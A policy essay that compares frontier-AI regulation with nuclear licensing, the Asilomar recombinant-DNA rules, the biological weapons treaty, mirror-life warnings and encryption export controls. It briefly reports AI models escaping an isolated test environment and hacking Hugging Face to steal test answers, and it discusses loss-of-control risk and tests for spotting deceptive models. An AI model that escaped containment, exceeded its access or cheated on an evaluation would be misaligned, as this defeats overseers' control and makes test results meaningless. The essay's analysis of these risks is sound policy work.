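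Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues (2020) broke down American construction costs by component. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. These categories don't completely isolate the effect of regulation, since a new rule can also raise supervision costs.

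Demand for electricity also grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and power companies cancelled coal plants as well as reactors. The NRC counts about 100 nuclear plants that began the licensing process but did not complete it "for various reasons", so critics can't blame the regulator for all of them.

The combined licence removed the risk that a company would finish a plant and then be unable to get an operating licence, but it didn't solve the cost problem. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received combined licences in 2012 and began operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the expected cost. Construction had started before the detailed design was complete, and the main contractor went bankrupt.

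### Deaths from burning coal instead

Germany closed roughly half its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to estimate how other plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated that the additional air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the closures cost society about $12 billion a year. In the 2022 published version, they lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, but still found that it far exceeded any plausible benefit from avoiding accidents and nuclear waste.

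Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang (2024) studied the decline in reactor construction after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. They estimated that the resulting air pollution caused the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. This figure is much less certain than the German one, because it depends on how many reactors countries would have built without the accident. American companies had already stopped ordering reactors in 1978.

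In Japan people also died because electricity became more expensive after the country's reactors shut down. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. They estimated that people used less heating and that, in 21 large cities alone, about 1,280 more people died in cold weather between 2011 and 2014.

These studies are good evidence that giving up nuclear power can kill more people than it saves. They are weaker evidence against licensing, since Germany's government closed working reactors for political reasons. Still, a regulator blamed for accidents but not for deaths from coal smoke will tend to be too cautious. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by delaying a model that would have helped find new medicines. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei has a similar worry, and wants binding safety rules for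 frontier models but faster approval for drugs that AI helps discover.

### Affirmative safety

Wasil and colleagues want to put the burden of proof on AI developers, as reactor licensing does on power companies. They call this "affirmative safety". A regulator would list the risks and set an acceptable level for each, and the developer would have to show that its work stayed below those levels. Their examples include limits of a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing control over AI and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unexpected economic shock.

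The examples don't specify a period or whether each limit applies to one model or to the whole industry. If companies train 50 such models a year and each carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of loss of control, the total risk over ten years is about 0.5 per cent. If 1 in 100,000 is instead the yearly limit for the whole industry, the total is 0.01 per cent.

Wasil and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice helps train a model, and an expert then checks whether it learned the task or just learned to give answers the novice would accept. In another test, a developer tries to pick out deceptive models from among 100 that behave identically, by examining only their internal workings. A developer could also submit mathematical proofs, or evidence of good security and emergency planning. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that in 2024 the methods for examining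 a model's internal workings were not yet good enough to strengthen a safety case much. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, can list a reactor's pumps and valves and measure how often each fails.

### State laws and Amodei's plan

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but none of them requires a licence. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's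 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supported all three laws but now thinks transparency is not enough. In June 2026 he proposed rules like those for aircraft, under which the government could block the release of a model that failed safety tests. He added that the most powerful systems might soon look more like nuclear materials and need stricter rules.

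Amodei (2026) went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026) describes the main proposals in *AI: Pacing 2.0*. Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check the model for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could stop a training run as well as a release.

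| Rules | Who checks the developer or operator? | Can the government stop it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor licensing | NRC staff, including inspectors at each plant | Yes, before construction and before operation |
| California and New York laws | No mandatory outside audit | No |
| Illinois law | Independent auditors, from 2028 | No |
| Amodei's plan | Agencies or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside the company | Yes, including during training |

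Parekh calls the power to stop training "something close to a license to train". But a reactor can't operate until the NRC approves it, whereas under Amodei's plan a developer could apparently go ahead unless the government blocked it. An understaffed or undecided agency would therefore delay a reactor but not a training run.

Amodei also wants a "speed limit" that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

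Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that there are six more generations of models once AI starts improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. In either case, the developer doesn't have to show that the model is safe when the wait ends. A waiting period is useful mainly if someone tests the model in the meantime and has the power to extend the wait.

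### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry gets its regulator to serve its interests instead of the public's. David Sacks, who advises President Trump, made this accusation against Amodei's plan. He argued that it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but smaller companies could not, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (CBS News) reports that in September he had said safety was up to the developers and fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

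Nuclear history partly supports Sacks. NuScale, an American start-up, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its application for approval of a new reactor design. A company with a proven design and steady income could afford this far more easily. But licensing did little to enrich the established reactor manufacturers, since they sold almost nothing in the United States for decades.

A revenue threshold like New York's would address much of the complaint about small companies. But VandeHei and Allen point out that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards.

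Anthropic's own record gives Sacks some support. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a leaked draft of a bill from the company would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. But in his November essay, Amodei says that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. He also says that complying with the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, a point Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

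In 1957 Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, because companies and insurers would not accept unlimited liability. According to Hatz, researchers have also studied this kind of nuclear liability law as a model for AI. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would probably ask for a similar cap, and Amodei argues in his essay against weakening liability.

### Regulating AI like electricity

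Another objection is that a reactor is the wrong comparison because it has one main purpose, while AI, like electricity, has thousands. The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) describes a hypothetical Department of Electricity, set up in 1900 to write a single code for houses, telephones, toys and toasters. Governments sensibly regulated the uses separately, with building codes for wiring and product rules for toasters. The technology writer Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument in 2026, comparing AI with industrialisation and proposing that governments regulate harmful uses.

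The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products. Because development and adoption take time, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which gives institutions time to adapt. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. In their view, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

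Governments license nuclear power plants because an accident at one can hurt people regardless of how the electricity is used. They regulate appliances such as toasters separately. The electricity example therefore doesn't show that governments should regulate only the uses of AI. Use-based rules are still right for most of what people do with AI, because existing regulators know more about their fields than an AI agency would. A hospital regulator, for example, knows more about diagnosis.

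Some dangers from AI also arise before anyone has chosen a use for it. An internal model can go wrong, or a thief can steal its weights, before the developer has any customers. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe gives little protection here, because a thief doesn't have to wait for businesses to adopt the model. According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

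On the day Amodei published his plan, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack takes too much computing power to be practical, but rules for released products would not have covered the models when they found it.

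## Genetic engineering and biological weapons

In February 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on conditions for resuming genetic experiments that they had voluntarily stopped. On 26 March, the Biological Weapons Convention came into force and banned germ weapons in every country that had joined. Neither agreement had inspectors. Biologists mostly kept to the Asilomar rules, but the Soviet government joined the Convention and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

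### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, was fairly easy to make and copy in bacteria. According to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, the main fear was that altered *E. coli* might escape and spread cancer.

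In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into bacteria. Other genetic research could continue. According to Vermeer, academic and industrial laboratories all observed the pause.

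Vermeer credits a small community of researchers who shared values and agreed that the risk was real. They also had to settle a narrow technical question, which is easier than an ethical one. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded much of the American work, so a biologist who ignored the pause risked losing the next grant. Nobody had a product to sell yet, and the first recombinant drug, human insulin, did not reach patients until 1982. The pause lasted only seven months, and its organisers had promised a meeting to decide what came next, so laboratories lost little by waiting.

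### Matching containment to risk

About 140 people came to Asilomar, mostly scientists, with some lawyers, officials and journalists. They agreed that anyone designing an experiment had to plan containment that matched the estimated risk (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*).

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
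|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally swap genes | Staff-only access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from mammals, which might contain hidden viruses | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria |
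| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

The participants put off some experiments altogether, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The scheme also used weakened bacteria. Biologists could breed strains that needed chemicals rarely found outside a laboratory, so that an escaped bacterium would soon die. For one class of these strains, the NIH later required that the inserted DNA survive in no more than one in 100 million cells outside the laboratory. A dense culture has about a billion bacteria per millilitre, so at that limit a one-millilitre spill would leave about ten survivors and a 10-litre spill about 100,000. This is a good reason to have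 stricter rules for large experiments.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could use physical theory to put an upper limit on the danger of igniting the atmosphere, but the biologists at Asilomar had no such theory. Berg and colleagues admitted that early estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive", and recommended starting with strict standards and changing them as evidence came in. They also asked for research on whether laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, which molecular biologists didn't usually study.

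### How the rules loosened

The NIH's guidelines, issued in June 1976, were stricter in places than the Asilomar recommendations. They applied only to research the NIH funded, though other federal agencies adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily. The NIH could punish people who ignored its rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without approval, and he lost some of his grants.

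The evidence was mostly reassuring. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ by accident. NIH scientists then tested the original fear directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The altered bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and several more times in the early 1980s, until most experiments no longer needed its approval.

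Asilomar is better evidence that scientists can agree on cautious rules before they understand a danger, and relax them afterwards, than that they can control a dangerous technology, which people often cite it to prove. Chehadé (2024), in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*, credits the conference with "preventing potential biohazards" and wants AI scientists to write the first rules for AI in the same way. But the feared germs proved very hard to make by accident, so there may have been no disaster to prevent. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted the whole affair. Asilomar would be a stronger precedent for AI if the biologists had also had to tighten their rules against their own interests.

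The organisers kept the agenda to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. This made agreement easier, but leaving out weapons looks worse in hindsight. Five Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus. According to Vermeer, the delegation said that "a world partitioned politically could nevertheless hold an undivided scientific community". At the time, their government was setting up a secret programme to use the new techniques in weapons.

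### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Its members may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful purpose. A laboratory can still grow anthrax to test a vaccine, so whether a culture is legal may depend on what its owner intends to do with it.

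A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government had long resisted inspections on its territory. The United States and Britain accepted a treaty without inspections partly because they thought germ weapons had little military value.

The Soviet programme grew after the treaty took effect. Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, ran much of it. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. They also used genetic engineering to make germs resist antibiotics, something Berg's letter had asked biologists not to do. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same.

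On 2 April 1979, a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. Alibek later said that workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody had replaced it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the plant, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect it.

In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat story plausible, took a team to Sverdlovsk and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip stretching from the plant to about four kilometres downwind. Farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The team published its findings in 1994, fifteen years after the leak. Western governments had already learned the scale of the programme from defectors, beginning with Vladimir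 Pasechnik in 1989.

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating an inspection system. The draft required countries to declare relevant sites and accept visits, with investigations if another member suspected a breach. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The talks collapsed, and the treaty still has no inspectors.

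The American objection had some technical basis. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing plutonium, but tracking quantities is less useful for bacteria because they multiply. If a harmless laboratory bacterium divides every 30 minutes and has enough food, a milligram of it can become a kilogram in about ten hours. A small theft therefore matters as much as a large one, and a government can destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it later. Model weights are similar in that a thief needs only one copy.

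Inspectors with enough power can find a biological weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria in 1988, although its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. In 1995, Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme. But Iraq accepted these inspections after losing a war, and the United States, Russia and China have never accepted anything like them.

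The ban helped make germ weapons disreputable. No government now admits to having them, and most members probably comply, though partly because germs work slowly and can infect the attacker's own troops. The treaty didn't stop the government that most wanted to cheat, and governments that obeyed it had no way to check whether their rivals did too. An unverified promise between Washington and Beijing not to build superintelligence would have the same weakness. It would probably be harder to keep, because both governments might expect superintelligence to be far more useful than germ weapons.

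### Gene-edited babies and mirror life

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, to make them resistant to HIV. He used CRISPR-Cas9, a cheap and precise editing tool. Scientists had called for a moratorium on such work in 2015, and Chinese regulations already forbade it. A court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Vermeer considers this a failure of governance, particularly because other researchers knew about the experiment and did not stop it. In 2019 scientists again called for a worldwide moratorium, but many leading researchers thought it unnecessary. The dispute was partly about ethics and involved far more people than the one in 1974, so agreement was harder to reach. Nearly everyone had kept to the earlier consensus, but one team was enough to break it. The direct effects were limited to a few children,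 but a pause on something that can spread needs much better compliance.

Mirror life is an example. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, and living things almost always use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems might be unable to fight it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not recognise it. It could spread through people, crops and wild animals with little to stop it.

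In December 2024, 38 scientists, by the count in CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, publicly warned against making mirror life. Some had worked towards it before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no group is known to be trying now, and that experts think success would take another 10 to 30 years. The EU, the United States and China had all funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019.

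The warning has been well received, though none of the responses is binding. GCBR Organization Updates (2026) lists explanatory articles from the World Health Organization and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, a British government commitment to work on the risk, and a joint statement by an American and a Chinese arms control organisation that nobody should ever create mirror life. Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, whose four leaders include the heads of the European Research Council and a Chinese research institute, is drafting recommendations for governments.

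It is difficult to decide where mirror-life research should stop. Single mirror molecules pose little risk and could be useful as drugs because they seem to last longer in the body, but the techniques for making them also bring a whole mirror cell closer. Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research* describes a continuum from mirror molecules, through mirror genomes and ribosomes (the structures that build proteins), to complete organisms. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a workshop where more than 125 people discussed how to govern the research as it develops rather than whether it should ever happen.

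The Asilomar method suits the early steps toward mirror life better than the last one, creating a living mirror bacterium. Biologists in 1975 could start with strict containment and learn from small experiments, but a single escaped mirror bacterium might multiply until it could no longer be contained. The Ethics Advice Mechanism therefore prefers preventing mirror life to preparing countermeasures. This restraint has required little sacrifice so far, because nobody earns money from mirror organisms and the useful mirror molecules remain legal.

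### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said the pause would not stop other AI research or affect products already on sale, and would apply to only "a very small pool" of developers. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

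No leading laboratory agreed to the pause. Vermeer writes that even many of the letter's authors and signatories ignored it. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company that year. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not promise to wait.

The proposed pause was about as short as the one in 1974 and needed very few organisations to agree, so a short duration and a small number of participants are not enough to make a pause hold. AI developers already had products and investors, and no common funder could cut them off. They also disagreed about whether the danger was real. Vermeer concluded in 2024 that a moratorium on AI was unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risk, but that an alarming incident might change this.

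### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI research done by AI could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It had 1,324 signatories by early August, according to Willison (2026). They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

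The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had spoken to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause." The signatories did not offer to stop anything themselves, whereas Berg and his colleagues gave up experiments of their own.

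The AI employees have a reasonable explanation for the difference, which is that if one company stops, its rivals continue, and the world may be no safer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. If that is the right model, a company would keep racing even if it knew the others had stopped, and only penalties would restrain it. But many signatories suggest they would slow down if everyone else did. Game theorists call that an assurance game, in which reliable verification might be enough.

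Nobody knows which description fits better, and the answer may differ between companies. The amount of money at stake is a reason to plan for penalties. Axios reports that about 40 per cent of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI. A company that trained a better model while its rivals waited could win many of their customers. Governments face a similar temptation, since American officials fear that slowing down would let China take the lead.

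| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror life, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial stakes | Low at first | Very low for whole organisms | Enormous |
| Who would have to stop | A small number of laboratories | No known active groups | A few leading companies, then their followers |
| Who could punish a breach | Research funders | Research funders, for public projects | No common authority |
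| Physical containment | Sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria | Untested, and one escape could be irreversible | Isolated computers, which have already failed once |

The most encouraging part of the comparison is that only a few frontier developers would have to agree at first. Their employees have already said publicly that the companies may need to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on the letter that companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. This would be a sensible first step, but it would not bind developers in other countries. Axios notes that Chinese open-weight models are catching up, which would reduce the time gained by any agreement among the leading companies.

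### Containment for AI models

AI companies have already borrowed the Asilomar principle that precautions should increase with risk. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy with safety levels loosely modelled on those for biological laboratories. OpenAI's policy has a "critical" tier, at which the company has pledged to stop development until it has better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts think the Hugging Face break-in may have reached that tier, but that OpenAI has not confirmed this. The NIH, by contrast, could enforce its guidelines on scientists who disagreed with them.

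Containment is also weaker for AI. A weakened strain of *E. coli* needs chemicals that it will rarely find outside the laboratory, so it usually dies if it escapes. A large AI model needs many advanced chips, which are also scarce, but commercial data centres around the world rent them out. To contain a model in the same way, developers would need to make stolen weights useless on anyone else's hardware, for example by keeping them encrypted except inside chips that check where they are running. Even that would not stop a model from causing harm through a network connection while running on its developer's own computers, as OpenAI's models did in July.

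## Export controls on encryption

From the 1970s until 2000, the US government tried to keep strong encryption software from spreading abroad, and for most of that time the law treated such software as a weapon. Like a file of AI weights, this software was easy to copy, so the controls are the closest precedent for controlling an AI model that already exists. They delayed strong encryption for ordinary users by years, but people who badly wanted it could still get it.

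### How public-key encryption works

Until the 1970s, the sender and receiver of a coded message needed the same secret key, so they had to exchange it safely before they could use it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way to avoid this exchange. In public-key encryption, each person has a public key and a private key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to that person, but only the private key can decrypt it.

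The best-known version, RSA, dates from 1977. With very small numbers, it works like this:

1. You multiply two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, to get 33. You publish 33 along with another number, 3, as your public key.
2. From the two primes you calculate your private key, which in this case is 7.
3. To send you the number 4, someone raises it to the power of 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends you the remainder, 31.
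4. You raise 31 to the power of 7, divide by 33 and find that the remainder is 4.

An eavesdropper who split 33 into 3 and 11 could calculate the private key. Real keys use primes about 300 digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to recover primes that large from their product with an ordinary computer.

According to Vermeer, the Defense Department made and used nearly all American encryption before the 1970s, and businesses had little need for it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that good encryption would make them unreadable. The government therefore kept encryption on the same export list as missiles and tanks, and exporters needed a licence.

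### The 1977 warning

In July 1977, as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was preparing a symposium where Hellman's group would present its work, IEEE member Joseph Meyer wrote to warn that the institute and the authors might face prosecution under laws on arms trafficking, atomic secrets and classified information. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* quotes his claim that "these modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect." *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says that Hellman's group consulted Stanford's lawyers and went ahead. The NSA also put a secrecy order on a patent application by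 George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but lifted it after he protested publicly.

Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's new director, then tried to get a law drafted on the model of the Atomic Energy Act, which might have made cryptography "born secret" like bomb designs. Stanford Magazine reports that an internal NSA history describes the bill as "dead on arrival". Officials would need a similar law to classify the mathematics of AI, as Andreessen says they threatened to do.

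Inman settled for a voluntary system, in which authors could send papers to the NSA before publication and the NSA could ask them to hold something back. Vermeer considers the system an initial success because researchers accepted that the government had legitimate concerns. But one person could defeat it by releasing a paper the NSA wanted withheld. In 1989, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's. An outside reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

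### Weak keys and the Clipper chip

The government had more success controlling products than papers, because companies that sell software abroad can't easily ignore export rules. By the early 1990s, companies could usually export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
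|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |

An intelligence agency could break 40-bit encryption by trying every key. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, did this with his institute's computers, taking eight days to break a message from the export version of the Netscape browser.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly but let the police listen. Each chip would have its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip would send a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. With legal authorisation, police could combine the two halves of the chip's key and use it to decrypt the key for the call.

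The following year, Matt Blaze of AT&T found that the receiving chip checked this block with only a 16-bit code. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would then have strong encryption that the police could not unlock. Few customers, especially abroad, wanted a Clipper phone whose keys the US government held. The government bought several thousand of the phones itself, but almost nobody else did.

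### Zimmermann, Bernstein and code as speech

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Friends posted it online, and copies soon reached other countries. In 1993 federal investigators began looking into whether this amounted to exporting a munition without a licence. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software.

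Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to "export" the source code, his paper about it or the instructions. He sued, and in 1996 a district court ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. The government moved encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules but still required licences. Under the new rules, officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, according to Internet Library.

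In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations", according to *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, by the press-freedom group RCFP. Judge Nelson dissented in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, arguing that the basic function of encryption source code is to control computers.

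In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, which people often cite as having settled that code is speech. The court did this so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government then loosened its export rules, and the rehearing never took place. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it didn't decide whether the export controls were lawful.

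These cases protect AI papers and training code better than model weights. Fletcher stressed that Bernstein's code was "text intended for human understanding", but nobody reads a model's weights to learn its developer's ideas. Weights fit Nelson's description better. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, though it exempted published weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so no court has tested it.

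### Why the controls ended, and what they cost

The government relaxed the controls in stages. In late 1996 it allowed exports of 56-bit products by companies that promised to develop a way for police to recover keys, and in 1998 it dropped that condition. From January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

By then, the controls were hurting American companies without keeping encryption away from foreigners. The mathematics was in journals and textbooks, and copying a program cost nothing. A 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Banks and online shops also needed strong encryption to protect their customers. A 1996 National Academies report had already concluded that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the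 disadvantages".

Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, though motivated users, who probably worried the NSA most, could still get it. The controls also slowed its use inside the United States, partly because some companies sold the same weak product everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions.

Some of the damage appeared much later. In 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Many web servers still accepted the old export-grade keys, and an attacker able to interfere with a connection could trick some browsers into using one. The attacker could then work out the key with about $100 of rented computing and read the traffic. More than a third of the servers that browsers normally trusted were vulnerable, including the one hosting the NSA's website. In 2023 researchers found weaknesses related to export controls in a radio standard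 that police forces use.

Inman himself later thought he should have worried less about academic cryptography, according to *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015).

### Which parts of AI resemble encryption

Published training methods and open weights share the features that defeated the encryption controls. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users.

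Zimmermann wrote PGP at home, but training a new frontier model takes a skilled team, data centres and very large numbers of scarce chips. Governments can count those chips and block their export. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity installed since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The encryption case is therefore a poor guide to whether governments can slow the training of new models, though it is useful for predicting what happens after someone publishes a model's weights.

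In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag between closed and open-weight models by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the current best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, but the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model.

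Three months probably underestimates the full gap. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private tests. The lag may be shorter on public tests because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

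The lag also depends on the skill. In October 2026 the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, according to Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards.

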